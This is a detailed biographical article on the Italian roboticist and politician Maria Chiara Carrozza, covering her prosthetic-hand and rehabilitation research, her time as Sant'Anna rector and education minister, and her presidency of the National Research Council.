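# Maria Chiara Carrozza: roboticist, minister and president of Italy's National Research Council

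## Her robotics research, from artificial hands to rehabilitation trials

Maria Chiara Carrozza, born in Pisa in 1965, is an Italian physicist and biorobotics engineer who has also run a university, a government ministry and Italy's largest public research body. Biorobotics is the branch of engineering that builds robots modelled on living bodies, or made to work with or inside them. Her own research has kept mostly to one corner of it: machines that replace, move or retrain a human limb. The CV on the website of the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, the Italian prime minister's office, gives exact dates for most of her posts, and later university and conference pages supply the rest:

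- 2005 to 2007: director of the research division, Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, Pisa
- November 2006 to at least October 2023: professor of industrial bioengineering and biorobotics, Sant'Anna
- November 2007 to March 2013: rector of Sant'Anna
- March 2013 to March 2018: member of the Chamber of Deputies
- April 2013 to February 2014: minister of education, university and research
- January 2018 to April 2021: scientific director, Fondazione Don Carlo Gnocchi
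- April 2021 to May 2025: president of the National Research Council (CNR)
- By July 2024 to the present: professor of bioengineering, University of Milano-Bicocca

The last two posts overlapped. Istat's *Scheda relatore/moderatore* (2024), a speaker's sheet for a statistics conference that July, lists her as both full professor at Milano-Bicocca and president of the CNR. Her chair is in the university's Department of Psychology, according to Internet Festival's *Maria Chiara Carrozza*.

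Carrozza spent most of her scientific career at Sant'Anna, a small, selective public university for applied sciences. She first studied physics, graduating from the University of Pisa in 1990, then began a PhD in engineering at Sant'Anna in October 1991 and finished it in January 1994. One of the main papers on her CV is a physics paper published in 1993, during that PhD. In it, a team of several dozen physicists measured a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter in the decay of particles called neutral kaons. The CV lists 297 publications and 30 patents as of June 2023. All ten of its main papers have several authors, so authorship alone does not show how much of each well-known result was hers.

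### The CyberHand

Carrozza's role is clearest in the CyberHand, a prototype artificial hand. She is first and corresponding author of the paper that describes it, *Design of a cybernetic hand for perception and action* (Carrozza, Cappiello and colleagues, 2006). The work started from surveys which found that 30 to 50% of people who have lost a hand or arm do not regularly wear their artificial hand. Many find that it cannot do enough, looks wrong or is hard to control.

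The best commercial hand of the time, the Otto Bock SensorHand, could pinch with about 100 newtons, roughly the weight of ten kilograms, but it had only one movement. Carrozza and her colleagues traced this limitation to its stiff fingers, which touch an object in only a few small places and so must squeeze hard to hold it. Squeezing hard takes a powerful motor, which leaves no room for a second one. Their solution was to make the fingers wrap around the object, increasing the area of contact and reducing the force needed.

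For this they used an underactuated hand, which has fewer motors than joints. Each of the CyberHand's five digits has three joints, and the thumb has a fourth that swings it across the palm. Six motors drive these sixteen joints, one to bend each digit and one to position the thumb.

A single motor can bend a finger's three joints by pulling a steel cable that acts as the tendon. The cable runs from the motor in the forearm, over a free-turning pulley at each joint, to the fingertip. When the motor pulls, the finger curls from the base outwards. If the first segment meets a bottle and stops, the cable can still slide over its pulley and bend the next joint, then the last, until the whole finger lies against the glass. The bottle itself sets the finger's final posture, so no computer has to work out the bottle's shape. When the motor releases the cable, springs in the joints straighten the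 finger.

The trade-off is a loss of dexterity, because the wearer cannot bend a fingertip without also bending the knuckle, and so cannot move an object within the grasp. The group also found true precision grips difficult, and attributed this to the hand's mechanics and stiff fingertips.

The controls were also kept simple. The wearer was to choose only a type of grasp and a level of force, and the first version offered four grasps: cylindrical, spherical, tripod (thumb and two fingers) and lateral (as when holding a key). A low-level controller then set the fingers in a starting posture and closed them until the total force reached the target. If one finger missed the object, the controller shared its force among the others. A small set of grasps covers more than 80% of those people use in a day, so the restriction is less limiting than it seems. Carrozza and colleagues also chose simple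 controls because evidence from surgery suggested that more channels between hand and nerve might bring little benefit. Patients whose own severed hand has been sewn back on have far more sensors and nerve connections than any prosthesis could offer, yet unless they are in their early teens or younger they recover poor function, apparently because the brain struggles to reinterpret the signals.

The hand's sensors fall into two groups. Inside the mechanism, some measure the angle of each joint, others the position of each motor, and strain gauges at the end of each cable measure its tension, much as receptors in human tendons do. On the surface, a flexible skin of on-off switches registers contact, and sensors in the fingertips measure force in three directions, which lets the controller detect an object's lift-off or slip. The comparison with a living hand that Carrozza and colleagues printed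 is a sober one:

| | Human hand | CyberHand |
|---|---|---|
| Independent joint movements | 22 | 16 |
| Force of a full grasp | over 500 N | about 70 N |
| Force between two fingers | over 100 N | under 5 N |
| Joint speed | 120° per second | 45° per second |
| Sensors | about 17,000 | 53 |

In tests, subjects achieved a stable grasp in 96% of trials, and the hand recovered within half a second when something disturbed its grip. The subjects were able-bodied, however, and the hand depended on two external computers. The nerve connection that gave the "cybernetic" hand its name was still only planned.

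A stand-alone CyberHand later served as the test hand in other experiments, including work reported in *Cognitive vision system for control of dexterous prosthetic hands*. In *The SmartHand transradial prosthesis*, Cipriani, Controzzi and Carrozza (2011) presented a successor that kept the underactuated fingers and fitted all the parts into the size and weight of a natural hand. A recent review, *System-Level Design and Integration of Dexterous Robotic Hands for Complex Manipulation*, still describes a trade-off between hands with one motor per joint, which suit delicate work but are heavy and complex, and underactuated hands, which are lighter, sturdier and easier to control.

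### Touch through the nerves

Sensors in a prosthetic hand are of little use to the wearer if the wearer can't feel what they detect. Dennis Aabo Sørensen, a Dane who had lost his left hand, told Medical Xpress, in *Amputee feels in real-time with bionic hand* (2014), that his ordinary prosthesis worked like a brake lever, closing when he squeezed and opening when he relaxed. He had to watch it constantly to avoid crushing what he was holding.

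In Rome in February 2013, he tried an artificial hand that gave him sensory feedback, as described in Robohub's *Lifehand 2 prosthetic grips and senses like a real hand* (2014). Surgeons had implanted electrodes in the nerves of his arm, and an algorithm turned readings from the hand's sensors into electrical signals for those nerves. *Restoring natural sensory feedback in real-time bidirectional hand prostheses*, by Raspopovic, Capogrosso and colleagues (2014), reports that he, the only participant, could control the strength of his grip and consistently use three distinct levels of force without seeing or hearing the hand at work. It also reports that he could identify the stiffness and shape of three different objects.

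Oddo, Raspopovic and colleagues (2016) moved from force to texture in *Intraneural stimulation elicits discrimination of textural features by artificial fingertip*. A machine slid plastic strips with parallel ridges under an artificial fingertip. The ridges were spaced 0.5 to 3 millimetres apart, and the spacing could change halfway along the strip. The fingertip's signal fed a mathematical model of a nerve cell, and each time the model cell fired, a stimulator sent a pulse of current into the median nerve, one of the main nerves of the hand. The subject then said whether the first half of the strip was coarser than the second, finer, or the same, so a guess had a one in three chance of being right.

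Four people with intact hands, stimulated through a needle in the arm, answered correctly in 107 of 138 trials (77%). One amputee with implanted electrodes answered correctly in 77 of 80 trials (96%). Oddo and colleagues attributed his better score to his earlier practice with the implant.

They also worked out what the subjects were probably feeling. Each ridge set off a burst of pulses, and the time between bursts was the ridge spacing divided by the sliding speed. At 10 millimetres a second, the speed used, ridges 2 millimetres apart gave a burst every 0.2 seconds. Differences in this interval tracked differences in spacing almost perfectly (R² = 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit), but differences in the average number of pulses per second hardly tracked them at all (R² = 0.066). The amputee must have been using the rhythm, since he could have learned almost nothing from the amount of stimulation.

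However, a machine moved the strip at a fixed speed and pressure. Someone stroking a tablecloth varies both, and Oddo and colleagues thought that handling that variation would probably take several channels of stimulation at once. The small number of amputees is a more serious limit. The participant in the texture study, identified as DAS, had too lost his left hand and had electrodes of this kind in his arm, so the two studies almost certainly involved the same man. His electrodes were removed after 30 days, as European rules required. In 2020, *Morphological Neural Computation Restores Discrimination of Naturalistic Textures in Trans-radial Amputees* extended the result to natural textures and to two amputees.

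Carrozza is a co-author of both the 2014 and the 2016 papers, but she led neither. She is 16th of 21 authors on the first and 13th of 17 on the second. In biomedical papers, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually directed it. The last author on both is Silvestro Micera, who had worked with her on the CyberHand. Carrozza's contribution to restoring touch lies more in the earlier hardware than in the experiments themselves. The silicon force sensor at the core of Oddo's fingertip comes from a 2005 design she co-authored, and the CyberHand group had built the same sensor into an experimental skin for its own hand.

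### Exoskeletons and CYBERLEGs

For people whose hand is weak or paralysed after a stroke, rather than missing, Carrozza's group turned to exoskeletons, robots worn on the body that support or move the wearer's limbs. Her profile at Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna lists a 2012 paper on a hand exoskeleton for rehabilitation after stroke. It covers the mechanical design and characterisation of the index-finger module alone, so it is not evidence that patients recover better. Another 2012 paper, which she wrote with Tommaso Lenzi, Stefano De Rossi and Nicola Vitiello, dealt with controlling powered exoskeletons through the electrical activity of the wearer's muscles. In 2015 she also acquired a business interest in the field as a founding partner of IUVO, a Sant'Anna spin-off that makes wearable robots. The automation company Comau and the prosthetics maker Össur later took part in IUVO.

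CYBERLEGs, which ran from February 2012 to January 2015 with €2.58 million from the EU, applied similar ideas to people who had lost a leg above the knee. Walking on an artificial leg takes them much more energy than walking did before, and according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, most end up preferring a wheelchair. The project combined a robotic leg with a battery-powered brace around the pelvis that helps both hips bend and straighten. The system was also meant to recognise when the wearer was about to make a movement, such as sitting down or standing up, and support it.

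ANSA reported in *World's first bionic legs presented* (2015) that, by the end, 11 people had tried the technology at the Fondazione Don Gnocchi in Florence. The O&P EDGE (2015), a trade magazine for prosthetics, reported that six people with above-knee amputations walked, sat, stood and climbed stairs with the prosthesis; the larger figure presumably includes people who tested other parts. Sant'Anna said in its press release, *Camminare di nuovo sarà possibile* (2015), that the tests confirmed the system's effectiveness, which is a strong claim for so few people. Tests this small could show that the leg worked, but hardly how much better it was than an ordinary prosthesis.

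The records of CYBERLEGs, a project sometimes linked with Carrozza, give her no leading role. Sant'Anna coordinated it, with Paolo Dario as its contact for the grant. Deutsche Sporthochschule Köln's *EC Grant FP7 Project "CYBERLEGS"* lists eight people, headed by Vitiello as project leader, but not Carrozza. The list is incomplete, since it also omits Dario, but ANSA too names Vitiello as coordinator. Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *CYBERLEGs Plus Plus* names Vitiello and Giuseppe Turchetti as scientific directors of the successor project, which ran from 2016 to 2020 with €4.3 million. Carrozza's connection was indirect, as she was rector of Sant'Anna when the first project began and had published on exoskeletons with Vitiello. Her Sant'Anna profile also describes her as coordinator of the institute's research area in neurobotics, which combines robotics and neuroscience.

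### The Don Gnocchi trial

Carrozza did not stand for parliament again in 2018. She returned to research, this time in medicine, a field that was new to her, as she told la Repubblica (2021). She was scientific director of the Fondazione Don Carlo Gnocchi, which b2match's *Fondazione Don Carlo Gnocchi ONLUS* describes as a non-profit network of 29 hospitals and care centres in nine Italian regions. Its institutes in Milan and Florence are IRCCS, a status the Italian state grants to hospitals that carry out clinical research. The network could test rehabilitation robots on hundreds of patients, more than any engineering laboratory could.

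The main result published in her time there is a randomised trial of robotic arm therapy after stroke, *Upper Limb Robotic Rehabilitation After Stroke* (Aprile, Germanotta and colleagues, 2020). She is the last of its 15 named authors, the position that normally goes to the senior figure. Enrolment ran from August 2016 to October 2017, before she took up the post, so the trial's design and most of the treatment also predate her arrival. Sant'Anna's repository record for the paper lists her contribution as "Supervision".

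At eight of the foundation's centres, Aprile and colleagues randomly assigned 247 people who had had a stroke between two weeks and six months earlier to robotic or conventional arm therapy. Both groups were to have 30 sessions of 45 minutes, five days a week. The robotic group used four devices: one for the shoulder and elbow on a flat surface, one for the fingers, one that tracked free movements of the whole arm, and one that carried the arm's weight while the shoulder moved. One therapist supervised three patients at once in the robotic group, while patients in the conventional group worked one-to-one with a therapist.

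The primary outcome was the change in the Fugl-Meyer score, which rates arm movement from 0 (complete paralysis) to 66 (normal). Assessors scored it from video without knowing which treatment each patient had received. Among the 190 patients measured at the end, the robotic group gained 8.50 points and the conventional group 8.57. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.40 points in favour of conventional therapy to 2.24 in favour of the robots. Aprile and colleagues took five points as the smallest change that matters to a patient. The interval excludes a difference that large, which is fairly good evidence that the treatments were equally effective.

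The robotic group also did no better on everyday activities, dexterity, pain, spasticity or quality of life. The only exception was the Motricity Index, a measure of strength, on which it gained 4.42 points more (P = 0.037). This result deserves little weight because chance alone would produce about one like it among the 15 secondary comparisons, and because the local therapists who took these measurements could not reliably be kept from knowing which treatment patients had received. Three months later the groups did not differ on any measure, though only 122 patients came back. PEDro, a database that rates physiotherapy trials, gives the trial by Aprile and colleagues 6 points out of 10. It lost points for incomplete follow-up and for not concealing the next assignment from those enrolling patients.

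With the robots, one therapist treating three patients achieved results that would otherwise have taken three therapists. For a hospital short of physiotherapists, that saving in staff may matter more than a few points on a scale.

A newer Italian trial has reopened the question of whether robotic therapy improves movement. Morone, Pournajaf and colleagues (2026), in *Exoskeleton-Assisted Therapy Enhances Upper Limb Motor Recovery in Early Subacute Stroke*, randomised 94 patients within three months of a first stroke to 25 sessions of either arm-exoskeleton therapy or conventional exercises, on top of the usual programme. Among those who finished, 68.4% of the exoskeleton group gained at least ten Fugl-Meyer points, against 31.8% of the controls. This large effect may be partly overstated, because the exoskeleton group started from a higher median score (16 against 10) and the statistical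 tests did not adjust for this. The exoskeleton group also lost 11 patients, mostly to Covid-19 and other illness, while the control group lost one. Counting every dropout as a failure narrows the gap to about 53% against 31%.

It is hard to say why the two trials disagree. Morone and colleagues used a single device that guides the whole arm in three dimensions, and they treated patients early. Timing alone cannot explain the difference, because Aprile and colleagues looked separately at patients in their first three months and found no advantage for robots there either. But in both the 2020 and 2026 trials, patients trained by robot moved blocks, used the arm in everyday tasks and looked after themselves no better than those who had ordinary therapy.

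Carrozza's papers have shifted from machines that move limbs to devices that measure movement. In 2022 she co-wrote a systematic review of machine-learning methods for predicting recovery after stroke. The publications listed on the University of Milano-Bicocca's *Carrozza Maria Chiara* page include two papers from 2024 on people with Parkinson's disease, one testing insoles fitted with sensors and the other a wearable device that gives patients feedback on how they walk.

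## Rector, minister and member of parliament, 2007 to 2018

### Rector of Sant'Anna

Carrozza became head of Sant'Anna in November 2007, at the age of 42. According to ANSA's *First woman head of research council tapped* (2021), this made her the youngest university rector in Italian academic history. In a press release on her second election, Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna (2010) said only that she was still the youngest rector in Italy and one of very few women in such a post. The school's claim is safer because it compares her only with rectors then in office.

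On 28 September 2010, Sant'Anna elected Carrozza to a second three-year term as its head, beginning that November. The school is small and had only 92 eligible voters, made up of all the full and associate professors and representatives of the researchers, the students and the technical and administrative staff. Carrozza received 64 of the 85 votes cast and needed 43, so there was no second round.

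When Carrozza first took office, she said that people get such a role and move forward by merit, as the interviewer recalled in IIT's *Interview with Professor Maria Chiara Carrozza, President of CNR* (2021). But a few years later she asked the conference of Italian rectors to secure quotas for women in university senates and governing boards.

The organisation of robotics at the school changed during these years. Carrozza coordinated the ARTS Lab until December 2007. By the time she became a minister in 2013, her chair was in the BioRobotics Institute, according to a profile on the news site Blitz Quotidiano. It is harder to establish how much she contributed to the institute as rector. In Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *Il Rettore Pierdomenico Perata*, her successor, Perata, praised her for choosing strategic goals well and laying the foundations of the school's further growth. But he named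 no particular reform, and he was congratulating a former superior on her promotion.

### Into parliament and government

On 14 January 2013 Carrozza agreed to head the centre-left Democratic Party's list in Tuscany for the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of parliament. The same day, she handed her duties as rector to Perata, then her deputy (Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, *Le funzioni di Rettore trasferite al Prorettore Vicario Pierdomenico Perata*, 2013). She won her seat, and resigned as rector on 26 February, the day after the results.

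Two months later Enrico Letta, also of the Democratic Party, formed a coalition of left and right and made her minister of education, university and research. Letta came from Pisa too, and did his doctoral training at Sant'Anna. Even so, Blitz Quotidiano counted Carrozza among the few real outsiders in his cabinet. The government took office on 28 April 2013 and lasted ten months.

### Decree-law 104

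Her main measure was decree-law 104 of 2013, which the government called "L'istruzione riparte" ("Education restarts"). A decree-law takes effect immediately but lapses unless parliament converts it into law within 60 days. The cabinet approved this one on 9 September, and it took effect on the 12th. Parliament had converted it into law 128 by 7 November, four days before it would have expired. In the conversion bill, *Conversione in legge del decreto-legge 12 settembre 2013, n. 104* (Camera dei deputati, 2013), the government justified the decree as relief for students, families and schools after years of spending cuts.

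The package was to cost €13 million in 2013, €305 million in 2014 and €400 million a year from 2015, Blitz Quotidiano reported. Higher duties on beer and other alcohol paid for most of it. *Dossier del Servizio Studi sull'A.S. n. 1150* (Senato della Repubblica, 2013) describes three rises between October 2013 and January 2015. The government also raised certain fixed taxes on property and registration from €168 to €200.

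Students gained most from an extra €100 million a year for university grants, starting in 2014. In its fact sheet *'L'istruzione riparte', approvato in Parlamento il pacchetto per Scuola, Università e Ricerca* (2013), the ministry stressed that this increase was permanent. The Chamber added a second source of money for the grants, 3% of certain sums that the agency for assets confiscated from organised crime pays into a state justice fund.

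In 2014, €15 million was available for secondary-school pupils, mainly to cover the cost of getting to school. The original text made good marks one of the conditions. The Chamber removed that condition, leaving need as the only criterion, and added help for disabled pupils. In its fact sheet, the ministry still described the money as meant for "capable and deserving" pupils.

The decree provided for a three-year plan, from 2014 to 2016, to give permanent posts to 69,000 teachers and 16,000 technical, administrative and auxiliary workers. About 26,000 of the teachers were for pupils with special needs. The other 43,000 were to replace people who retired and to fill vacant posts, as Blitz Quotidiano explained, so the plan would not put 69,000 more teachers in classrooms. The ministry expected more than 52,000 pupils with special needs, whose teachers had been changing from year to year, to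 get a permanent teacher.

The decree let regions take out 30-year loans at favourable rates, from lenders including the European Investment Bank, to repair schools or build new schools, gyms and student residences. The state would pay the instalments, and the spending would not count against the limits on regional budgets.

The decree abolished a bonus that university applicants received for good school marks, which caused the first of two disputes described below. It also introduced a single national ranking for young doctors applying to specialise.

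Many of the remaining items were small:

| Measure | Money |
|---|---|
| Wireless internet in secondary schools | €15 million over 2013 and 2014 |
| Extra teaching to prevent early school leaving | €15 million over 2013 and 2014 |
| Textbooks and e-readers on loan to poorer pupils | €8 million over 2013 and 2014 |
| Advice on further study and careers | €1.6 million in 2013, then €5 million a year |
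| An extra hour of geography in technical and vocational schools | €13.2 million over 2014 and 2015 |
| Training for school staff | €10 million in 2014 |
| Free entry to state museums for teachers | €10 million in 2014 |

Carrozza said she was proud of the change of direction, but called the law only a first step towards a real reform of the system. Much of it depended on further decrees, often issued jointly by several ministers. The Italian Senate's *Adempimenti previsti dal "decreto istruzione"* lists the deadlines. Carrozza and the economy minister had until 2 December 2013 to divide the pupils' €15 million among the regions. The rules for the building loans were due by 12 February 2014, and those for fire safety in schools by 12 May. The Letta government left office on 22 February, so a good part of the work fell to its successors. The figure of 69,000 teachers referred to planned rather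 than actual hiring, and the ministries were to review it every year and revise it if necessary.

### The entrance-test bonus

Some Italian degree courses, including medicine and architecture, admit a fixed number of students by a national test. Carrozza's predecessor, Francesco Profumo, had decided to apply a 2008 rule that gave four to ten extra points to applicants who scored at least 80 out of 100 in their school-leaving exam. VareseNews' *Le critiche al “bonus maturità” arrivano al Ministero* (2013) reported that student representatives from Varese took their objections to the ministry in May 2013, arguing that the bonus would penalise students in the north.

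Profumo's new arrangements had also coincided with a fall of 60 to 70% in sign-ups for medicine and architecture, according to Blitz Quotidiano. Carrozza moved the 2013 tests to September, and sign-ups recovered. Registrations for medicine rose 23% from the year before, to 84,165 for 10,157 places. But she kept the bonus, telling la Repubblica that freezing it might have been best but was not possible. In June she said that it rested on a law still in force. She changed the calculation to compare pupils with others who had faced the same examiners, rather than with the whole country, Blitz Quotidiano reported.

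By September the bonus was worth between one and ten points. The test had 60 questions, each worth 1.5 points for a right answer and minus 0.4 for a wrong one. Ten points therefore equalled almost seven correct answers, a large advantage when there were eight candidates for every place.

The veterinary test took place on 3 September, the test for nursing and other health professions on the 4th, the medicine test on the 9th and the architecture test on the morning of the 10th. According to the Consiglio dei Ministri (2013), the cabinet met at 11.25 on the morning of the 9th and approved the decree-law that abolished the bonus. VareseNews' *Test d'ingresso* (2013) reported that 665 people sat the medicine test that day at the University of Insubria alone.

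According to a press report reposted by Gilda Napoli, the Naples branch of a teachers' union, Letta said the bonus had created unacceptable inequalities. Carrozza explained that it had proved hard to apply. She promised to reward school results in other ways, such as grants, and a commission was already looking for alternatives.

The quality of the rule hardly mattered to applicants who had counted on their extra points. Parents protested on television, and the consumer group Codacons announced that it would challenge the abolition in court. Blitz Quotidiano reported that Codacons thought the bonus badly flawed but wanted the abolition struck down anyway. The objection to the timing is hard to answer, because a decree-law can repeal an existing law and the government could in principle have acted in June, before anyone sat a test.

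Parliament settled the matter with an amendment that opened extra places to about 2,000 applicants who would have got in with the bonus, according to Blitz Quotidiano. They could enrol at once or wait until the following year. Nobody admitted without the bonus lost a place, and the universities had to take in the additional students. The ministry published the new ranking on 18 December, well into the academic year. Some lawsuits continued after that. One applicant who had hoped for La Sapienza in Rome objected to being sent to Sassari, in Sardinia.

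### The teachers' pay rises

The second dispute began with an accounting problem. Teachers' pay in Italian state schools rises only with seniority, in steps after roughly 9, 15, 21, 28 and 35 years of service. At a hearing before the Senate's education committee, Carrozza put the gross monthly pay of an upper-secondary teacher at €1,747 at the start of a career and €2,742 after 35 years (Senato della Repubblica, *Audizione del ministro dell'istruzione, dell'università e della ricerca Maria Chiara Carrozza*, 2014).

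In 2010 the government had decided that the years 2010 to 2012 would not count towards school employees' seniority, so every pay rise would come three years late. On 4 September 2013 the Letta government extended the freeze to 2013, but the text did not appear in the official gazette until 25 October. By then about 50,000 school employees had moved up a pay step and had been drawing higher pay since January. Because the freeze was retroactive, they owed the money back.

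In late December the economy ministry gave notice that it would recover the sums at €150 a month. They came to about €600 to €700 a person, according to a press report reposted by Gilda Napoli. The news broke in early January. Unions threatened a general strike, and Carrozza sided with the teachers and asked for the decision to be reversed, as Intravaia (2014) reported in la Repubblica. The economy ministry replied that the law obliged it to collect. The economy minister, Fabrizio Saccomanni, then said that his staff only carried out instructions and that the education ministry had never sent any, according to Blitz Quotidiano.

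Il Sole 24 Ore (2014) reported that Letta met both ministers on 8 January and announced that no one would have to repay. Both ministers had a case, since Saccomanni's officials were applying a rule in force and Carrozza could point out that the confusion had begun under the previous government, before an election. But their own cabinet had extended the freeze, and four months had passed in which either ministry could have dealt with those already paid.

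Another decree-law solved the problem by counting 2012 towards seniority again. The 50,000 had thus earned their rise before the 2013 freeze began, and could keep it. The decree also ended the freeze for 2014. Carrozza told the senators on 22 January that her ministry had no spare money for this. The money would come from the fund that pays school staff for extra work, such as remedial lessons, sport, projects in deprived areas and cover for absent colleagues.

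This fund had already shrunk from about €1,480 million in the school year 2010–11 to €984 million in 2013–14, a drop larger than the annual value of decree-law 104. One reason was that the unions had already made the same exchange once, giving up €350 million of extra pay to win back the year 2011. Most of them wanted to do so again. Expecting a deal, the ministry had sent schools only €521 million for the current year and held back €463 million.

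Senators thanked Carrozza for her openness but attacked the bargain. Fabrizio Bocchino of the Five Star Movement, an opposition party, asked what kind of victory gave schools no extra money and cost pupils activities. Stefania Giannini, from a party in the coalition, who became education minister a month later, blamed the education ministry's dependence on the economy ministry. In a protest titled *Sospesa la restituzione degli scatti di anzianità* (2014), a union put the cuts to schools at nearly €950 million, including the frozen pay rises, and recalled Carrozza's promise that there would be no more cuts.

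Carrozza criticised the system of automatic rises, telling the committee that promotion by seniority alone was outdated and that Italy needed to rethink teachers' contracts and careers. The Chamber gave final approval to the rescue by 416 votes to one, with 97 abstentions, according to Blitz Quotidiano. The law kept the disputed pay in place until talks with the unions settled the terms for 2012.

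### Money for research

Decree-law 104 also changed funding and hiring rules for Italy's public research bodies. They already received at least 7% of their main state fund as a reward for performance, and the decree tied most of that share to the national evaluation of research quality. It allowed the national institute of geophysics and volcanology to hire up to 200 people, chiefly to monitor earthquakes and volcanoes. It also let research bodies recruit scientists without first considering redundant public employees.

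In October 2013 Carrozza set aside €1.6 million so that these bodies could appoint outstanding researchers directly, as Corriereuniv's *Ministro Carrozza* (2013) reported. She and Flavio Zanonato, the minister for economic development, had also agreed to draw up a joint national research programme for 2014 to 2020. In October their ministries asked the regions to contribute, and MIUR's *Programma Nazionale per la Ricerca (PNR) 2014-20* (2014) described the state of the plan on 31 January, three weeks before the government left office.

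Her best-known research measure was SIR, short for Scientific Independence of young Researchers. LiveUniversity's *Il Miur stanzia oltre 47 milioni di euro per i nuovi ricercatori* (2014) presented it as her initiative, modelled on the European Research Council (ERC), the EU body that funds individual scientists based on the quality of their proposals. The ministry had already run yearly calls for young researchers under another name.

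MIUR's *Bando relativo al programma SIR (Scientific Independence of young Researchers) 2014* (2014) required applicants to be under 40, to have finished their doctorate within the past six years (with allowances for parental leave and illness) and to have published at least once without their supervisor. They could request up to €1 million over three years, in any subject, and would control the money themselves. If the winner had no permanent job at the host university or institute, the host received an extra 10% of the project's cost, which gave it a reason to take in outsiders. For each of three broad areas, an Italian committee was to pick a panel of three scientists from names proposed by the ERC's scientific council.

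The budget was €47.2 million, and the ministry received 5,250 proposals. Even at an average of €250,000 each, a quarter of the maximum, the money would have covered fewer than 190 proposals, or under 4%. The selection procedure also broke down. Each panel of three had to assess an average of 1,750 proposals, and in September 2014, six months after the application deadline, the ministry changed the rules, as MIUR's *Decreto 2 febbraio 2016* (2016) records. The selection ended only in June 2015, well over a year after Carrozza left the ministry.

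One of the unsuccessful applicants, the classicist Fabio Tutrone, described the result in an open letter to the new prime minister, Matteo Renzi, published by ROARS as *Appello al Presidente del Consiglio dei Ministri On. Matteo Renzi* (2015). Anonymous reviewers had twice given him full marks. He was then among 70 candidates interviewed in the humanities and social sciences, of whom 40 received grants. Tutrone had an obvious interest in the matter, but he quoted the panel's minutes, which recorded that the projects tied at the top exceeded the planned number by 43%. He concluded that the interviews had served mainly to cut the list to fit the budget. He also pointed out that there was no money for a new call in 2015. Carrozza's design followed the ERC's standards fairly closely, but a scheme meant to launch independent careers needs regular calls, and this one did not return the following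 year.

### A deputy until 2018

After the government fell, Carrozza kept her seat in the Chamber. She sat on the committee for productive activities, commerce and tourism from March to May 2014, then on the committee for foreign and European affairs. In an interview with Simona Corcos for the website LabParlamento, she argued that Italy could become a pilot country for new technology if the government took the lead.

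She did much of her work on science in these years outside parliament. In 2015 she joined the board of Piaggio, the maker of Vespa scooters. In November 2016 Italy's professors and researchers in bioengineering elected her president of their national group, according to Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's announcement, *Bioingegneria, Maria Chiara Carrozza eletta presidente del suo Gruppo nazionale*. In 2017 she joined a task force on artificial intelligence at AgID, the government's digital agency.

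For the European Commission she chaired the mid-term evaluation of two very large research programmes, one on graphene and the other on the human brain. Member states, researchers and other interested parties had to be consulted at several stages. She later told IIT that the work had taught her patience.

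## President of the National Research Council, 2021 to 2025

### The council and the appointment

The CNR dates from 1923. Its institutes work in almost every discipline, from physics to the humanities, and the council's tasks include passing results on to industry and advising the state. In 2021 it had 88 institutes in seven departments, and about 220 units with their own spending power. In *Finally, a new president for the National Research Council*, Defez and Mocella (2021) put its budget at €900 million and its number of researchers at 8,500. The 8,500 figure, which other coverage repeated, is actually the size of the whole staff. According to the Corte dei conti, Italy's court of auditors, the council had 8,327 permanent employees at the end of 2021, of whom 4,669 were researchers (*Determinazione e relazione sul risultato del controllo eseguito sulla gestione finanziaria*, 2023).

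The minister of university and research chooses the president. The minister first names a selection committee, which invites applications and, if enough people apply, proposes five names. A president can serve two four-year terms. The president sits on a five-member board. Researchers and technologists (the CNR's senior technical specialists) elect one other member, and the minister appoints the remaining three on proposals from the university rectors, business associations and the regions.

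Carrozza's predecessor reached the end of his term in February 2020. The search for a successor had begun in late 2019, but the pandemic interrupted it, and emergency legislation kept him in office until 31 December. A government crisis in January 2021 caused another delay. Cristina Messa, the minister in Mario Draghi's new government, had promised to fill the post quickly, according to Research Professional News' *Maria Carrozza accepts position, ending months of leadership uncertainty at CNR*. She opened a call for candidates on 8 March and appointed Carrozza on 12 April.

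Carrozza was the first woman to lead the council in its almost 100-year history. In EurOcean's *Maria Chiara Carrozza is the new president of CNR*, she called this an unprecedented challenge and responsibility. She told IIT that women had been unable to reach a critical mass at the top of Italian science, and that she hoped appointments like hers would stop being news. She also noted that a woman, Messa, had chosen her.

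### The recovery plan

The delay came while Italy was drawing up its National Recovery and Resilience Plan (PNRR), the programme of EU-funded spending after the Covid-19 pandemic, with about €14 billion for research and development. Defez and Mocella, who both worked at the CNR, wrote that the council had lacked strong management during the negotiations. Many of their colleagues disliked the draft and feared that it would leave the CNR with a smaller role. Carrozza had been president for barely a fortnight when the government submitted the plan to the European Commission in late April, according to ESRFnews' *Living to serve* (2021). She could therefore do little about the text and could have influence only once the competition for the money began.

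From December 2021 the ministry invited bids from large research consortia. Each had to set up a permanent legal body, called the hub, to manage the project. Groups of universities, research bodies and companies, called spokes, did the research. According to the Corte dei conti's *Determinazione e relazione sul risultato del controllo eseguito sulla gestione finanziaria* (2025), which covers the 2023 accounts, the CNR takes part in 26 hubs: five national centres, eight regional innovation ecosystems, eleven thematic partnerships and two health programmes. Joining them committed the CNR to about €3.7 million in capital and membership fees, most of it spread over several years.

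The CNR proposed three of the 26 itself: the National Biodiversity Future Center, the artificial intelligence partnership FAIR, and the medical robotics programme Fit4MedRob. It had clearly kept its place in Italian research, despite its staff's fears in 2021. But in most of the 26 it was one partner among many, so the number of memberships is a rough guide to its influence.

The projects also burdened the institutes. The council's own evaluation body, the Organismo Indipendente di Valutazione del CNR, called the projects a great opportunity but found that keeping to the timetables and accounting for the money had taken a great deal of time and resources.

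### Fit4MedRob

Of the three programmes, Fit4MedRob ("Fit for Medical Robotics") was the closest to Carrozza's own research. It aims to use robots and related digital technology to change rehabilitation and care for people with reduced movement, sensation or cognitive ability. In *Fit for Medical Robotics* (2023), the ministry of university and research (MUR) put the total cost at €128.1 million and its own grant at €126 million. According to ResearchItaly, the ministry's research portal, the money comes from a national investment plan that Italy set up to complement the PNRR, not from the PNRR itself.

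The CNR and Sant'Anna coordinate the programme. Portale SIVA's *Fit for Medical Robotics* (2022) lists 24 partners: ten universities and research centres, eleven IRCCS or other clinical centres, and three companies. ResearchItaly gives the total as 25.

The programme brought together Carrozza's subject, her old university and the body she now ran, but other people led the science. The agenda for a project meeting lists Paolo Ravazzani of the CNR as scientific coordinator and Christian Cipriani of Sant'Anna, who had built the SmartHand with her, as scientific director. As president, Carrozza headed the institution that proposed the programme, and she promoted it in public.

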